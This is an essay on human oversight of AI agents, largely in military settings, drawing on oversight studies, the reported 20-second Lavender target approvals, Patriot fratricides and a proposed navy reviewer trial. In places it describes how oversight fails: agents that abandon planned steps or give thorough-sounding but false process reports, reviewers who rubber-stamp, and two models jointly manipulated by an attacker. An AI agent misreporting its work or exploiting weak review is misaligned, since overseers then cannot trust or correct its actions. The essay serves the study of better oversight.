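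The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the agent's work for another 12 people, who found the most errors with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and the fewest with a flowchart of the process. They built the better ideas into a new display and tested it on 12 more people, who found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy barely changed (0.18), and when they missed an error, they were considerably more confident that the agent was right (0.85). A headquarters that judged the display by speed and user confidence would have considered it a success. With so few people, though, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

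People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. This is a poor test of whether the answer is right, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a single page. On the night watch, a report of "checked radar, checked allied feeds, compared speed with known patterns" sounds thorough even if one of the feeds never responded.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of dividing work between a person and an agent. Its 48 participants supervised agents on live websites. Plan-based strategies led to fewer problematic actions by the agent, but they did not improve people's ability to correct such actions as much once they appeared on screen. No strategy was rated best by users on every measure. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they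 could see that a moment called for judgment. For the patrol boat, these results favour setting permissions carefully before it sails, rather than relying on a promise that someone will watch the screen.

Developers who use agents every day divide the work in a similar way. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of software agents for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. These users restricted the agent before it started, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. They wanted oversight to be efficient rather than perfect, so they took shortcuts. Some treated passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. According to Mitchell and colleagues, some also treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, although coding agents often abandon planned steps.

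Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked for the same company as the researchers, and interviews can't measure how many errors the shortcuts let through. Still, these were skilled people at well-resourced firms who chose to use agents and could usually undo a mistake, which an officer who has to approve warning shots can't do.

### Twenty seconds for a target in Gaza

The best-known claim about routine approval in war comes from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, which relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described the military's use of Lavender, the scoring system whose operators reportedly checked little more than a target's sex. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, approved dozens a day, and added nothing except a stamp of approval. According to the investigation, the military knew that about 10 per cent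 of the system's identifications were wrong.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definition. The two sides disagree about what the software did, but both could be right about the review, since officers can skip an examination that the army requires. Outsiders would need records of individual approvals to find out.

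If the officers' account is accurate, longer checks were possible. Checking sixty targets takes 20 minutes at 20 seconds each and five hours at five minutes each. The longer checks would have required much more staff time, but the targets were people on a list, so the decisions were less urgent than they would be for missiles already in the air. However, if nearly all the wrongly listed people were men, checking their sex would have caught almost none of the errors, however long it took.

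### Overruling a Patriot battery

Human reviewers sometimes have little time to decide. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew of two. The operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. In April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, recounts both cases from John Hawley's 2017 study *Patriot Wars*.

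The Army responded by putting launchers on standby, so that they could fire only after a person took a deliberate step. In the second case, a tactical director ordered launchers back to ready status, meaning only to prepare, but the order automatically set off an engagement. Hawley concluded that the director either didn't know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. The director had the authority to hold fire but misunderstood the effect of an order that the Army's own safeguard had just made more important.

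In the Gaza approvals, a strike could not go ahead until an officer approved it, but the systems in these cases fired unless someone stopped them, so hesitation let them fire. The Patriot crews also had reason to fear hesitating, because an incoming missile could have killed them. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The Patriot record supports their view, even though its software was much older and followed fixed rules.

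### When review makes decisions worse

A person who can overrule a correct machine can also cause harm. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers. The flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can, and a pilot's correction makes a crash more likely. The Navy's manual instructs the pilot to "attempt to remain out of the loop" while monitoring the launch closely.

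Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to hurt performance when the AI was better alone and improve it when the person was. A reviewer who knows more about the task than the agent does, such as a harbour pilot who knows the strait, may therefore well improve on the agent's work.

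False reports are usually rare, so a reviewer can easily add more errors than they remove. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 reports, 20 of them false, and a reviewer catches half of the false ones. This removes 10 errors, but if the reviewer also rejects 3 per cent of the 980 true reports, they add about 29. To reduce the total number of errors, this reviewer must wrongly reject fewer than one true report in 98. The review may still be worthwhile for reports of nuclear cargo, where approving a false report is far worse than delaying a true one. For routine supply reports, where the two mistakes are about equally harmful, it would be better to check a sample.

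Review can also shift blame without improving the decision. Boardman and McNeish use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs responsibility for a system they could not really influence, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The Gaza officer who called himself a stamp of approval was describing something close to this. A commander who gives someone 20 seconds per target has already made the important decision and should answer for it. Passi and Singh (2026) direct their recommendations in *The Oversight Fallacy* at the builders and deployers of agents, who control most of the conditions of review.

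Kahn argues that militaries can shape the conditions of review better than most companies, because they control training, doctrine and testing. For instance, a headquarters can require officers to open the original manifest before approving a boarding. Kahn doesn't conclude that militaries should remove human reviewers.

### Comparing the remedies

Showing reviewers the sources before the conclusion is meant to prevent anchoring. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people agreed with an AI's decision more often when they saw it before forming their own. A record that ties each claim to its evidence makes it practical to show the sources first. However, a list of citations did only moderately well in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' comparison, so access to the sources doesn't guarantee that people will use them well.

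There is better support for asking reviewers for their own judgment first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose ingredient swaps to make meals healthier. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did, but they didn't eliminate it, and people liked them least. The combined result doesn't show how much deciding first contributed. An officer with two days to assess a freighter can make a judgment before seeing the AI's, but perhaps can't do so for every contact on a busy night.

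Adding a second reviewer may not catch more errors. In a simulated cockpit experiment in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that pairs were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation failed to flag and to follow its wrong instructions. A second reviewer, like a second agent, is more useful with different evidence and no knowledge of the first one's verdict.

Officers who supervise fewer agents have more time to review each proposal. If each agent sends five proposals an hour, an officer supervising eight agents has 90 seconds per proposal, and one supervising four has three minutes. Richard and colleagues cite research on remote supervision in which the time available to intervene was among the best predictors of success, often a better one than experience. The extra time is wasted if the officer has only the agent's own summary to study. Halving the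 load is also expensive because it doubles the number of officers needed, and organizations buy agents partly to reduce staffing.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force. The rule would exempt defensive systems that can't tolerate any delay, and commanders could waive it if they notified Congress. The group bases the figure partly on a laboratory study of drivers. It says that people can't grasp a situation in less than about three seconds, and that extra time helps most up to about seven seconds. It calls five seconds a precondition for oversight but doesn't claim it is enough.

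The five-second minimum would have changed little in the cases usually cited for it. The exclusion would probably exempt a Patriot battery, and the 20 seconds reported in Gaza is four times the minimum. The group says an operator with ten seconds or less can't process a recommendation and override it, which makes five seconds hard to defend as a meaningful minimum. A legal minimum could still stop a designer from building a weapon that gives its operator only one second. But an officer can't check a manifest, query a second feed or find an old note about a school in five seconds, and a command under pressure might start to treat the minimum as the normal allowance.

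### What 240 testing practices leave out

Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, to see how far testing can support official assurances about military agents. They identified eight assumptions behind those practices and argue that agents weaken all eight.

| What testers assume | Why agents weaken it | What testers might still show |
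|---|---|---|
| They can describe the relevant behaviour, inputs and connections in advance (three assumptions). | An agent chooses sources and tools as it goes and may gain new sub-agents. | The agent is reliable in one defined role, its unsafe plans are recognisable, and software blocks certain actions. |
| Repeated runs are comparable, evidence stays current and the goal stays fixed (three assumptions). | Runs vary, memory builds up and the agent revises its subgoals. | Normal variation has known limits, and staff can detect, trace and correct a departure from it. |
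| Tests of the parts predict the whole (one assumption). | Agents act on text that other agents write during the mission. | The assembled team passes its own tests, and staff can trace its errors. |
| A person can understand the system and intervene in time (one assumption). | Agents are opaque, changeable and fast. | Not assessed. |

An agent might propose moving a maintenance unit between two support areas, and also moving the unit that screens the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts cases by type would file both as "reassign a unit" and might test only the harmless one. The test result would be correct but would not cover the dangerous proposal. Testing models separately can be just as misleading. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, two models each gave in to an attacker less than 3 per cent of the time, but an attacker who used them together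 succeeded 43 per cent of the time.

The narrower claims in the table depend on methods that are often new and not validated in military command. Some evidence can come only from use, so Richard and colleagues want approvals to expire.

They give two reasons for not assessing supervision. First, supervision is a property of the operator and the system together, so testing it requires experiments on people, which their collection of practices did not cover. Second, assessing it requires knowing how the agent normally behaves. For example, nobody can tell whether an officer trusts an agent too much without first measuring how often the agent is right.

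### A trial of the reviewers

A navy could run such an experiment in a simulator by having an agent write reports on old cases with known outcomes. Staff would check the true reports and then make some false ones, each with a single fault: a search that never took place, a missing "possibly", a forged manifest, or an unsupported conclusion drawn from true facts. Officers would accept or reject each report and write down why. Their reasons would help show whether an officer who rejected a forged manifest had spotted the forgery or had only misread the ship's name.

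Staff would assign officers at random to four groups:

- The agent's report only.
- The report, with links to its log and sources.
- The sources first, then the officer's own written judgment, then the report.
- The sources only, with no report from the agent.

The last group, who see only the sources, shows whether reading the agent's report makes officers miss false claims. If this group recognises 70 per cent of the false claims and officers who also see the report recognise 45 per cent, the report is causing errors that better training in reading manifests won't fix.

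In a trial of human reviewers, false reports should be about as rare as they are in service. If an officer reviews 500 reports, 10 of them false, and spends three minutes on each of the 500, the trial takes 25 hours, or five watches of five hours. A shorter trial in which half the reports were false would keep the reviewers alert and make them look better than they are.

The navy would need about 97 independent verdicts on false reports in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between a group that catches 40 per cent of them and one that catches 60 per cent. Ten verdicts from one officer aren't independent, because a careless officer will miss several. If the correlation between them is 0.1 (an assumption to check in a pilot study), ten verdicts from one officer are equivalent to about five independent ones, so each group needs 19 officers. Four groups would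 need 76 officers and 1,900 hours of their time.

The navy would also have to count the true reports that officers wrongly reject. Suppose officers who have only the report catch 4 of the 10 false reports and wrongly reject 1 per cent of the 490 true ones, while officers who judge first catch 6 and wrongly reject 4 per cent. Judging first then prevents two more false approvals but causes about 15 more wrong rejections, so it is better if a false approval does more than about seven times as much harm as a wrong rejection. A false approval probably does that much harm for boardings but probably not for fuel deliveries, so the navy might sensibly use both methods.

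Once the basic result is clear, staff could repeat the trial with 20 seconds per report, or with twice as many agents per officer, to see how quickly the catch rate falls. They should also repeat it with the same officers after six months of using the agent, when they will have had time to get used to approving its reports.
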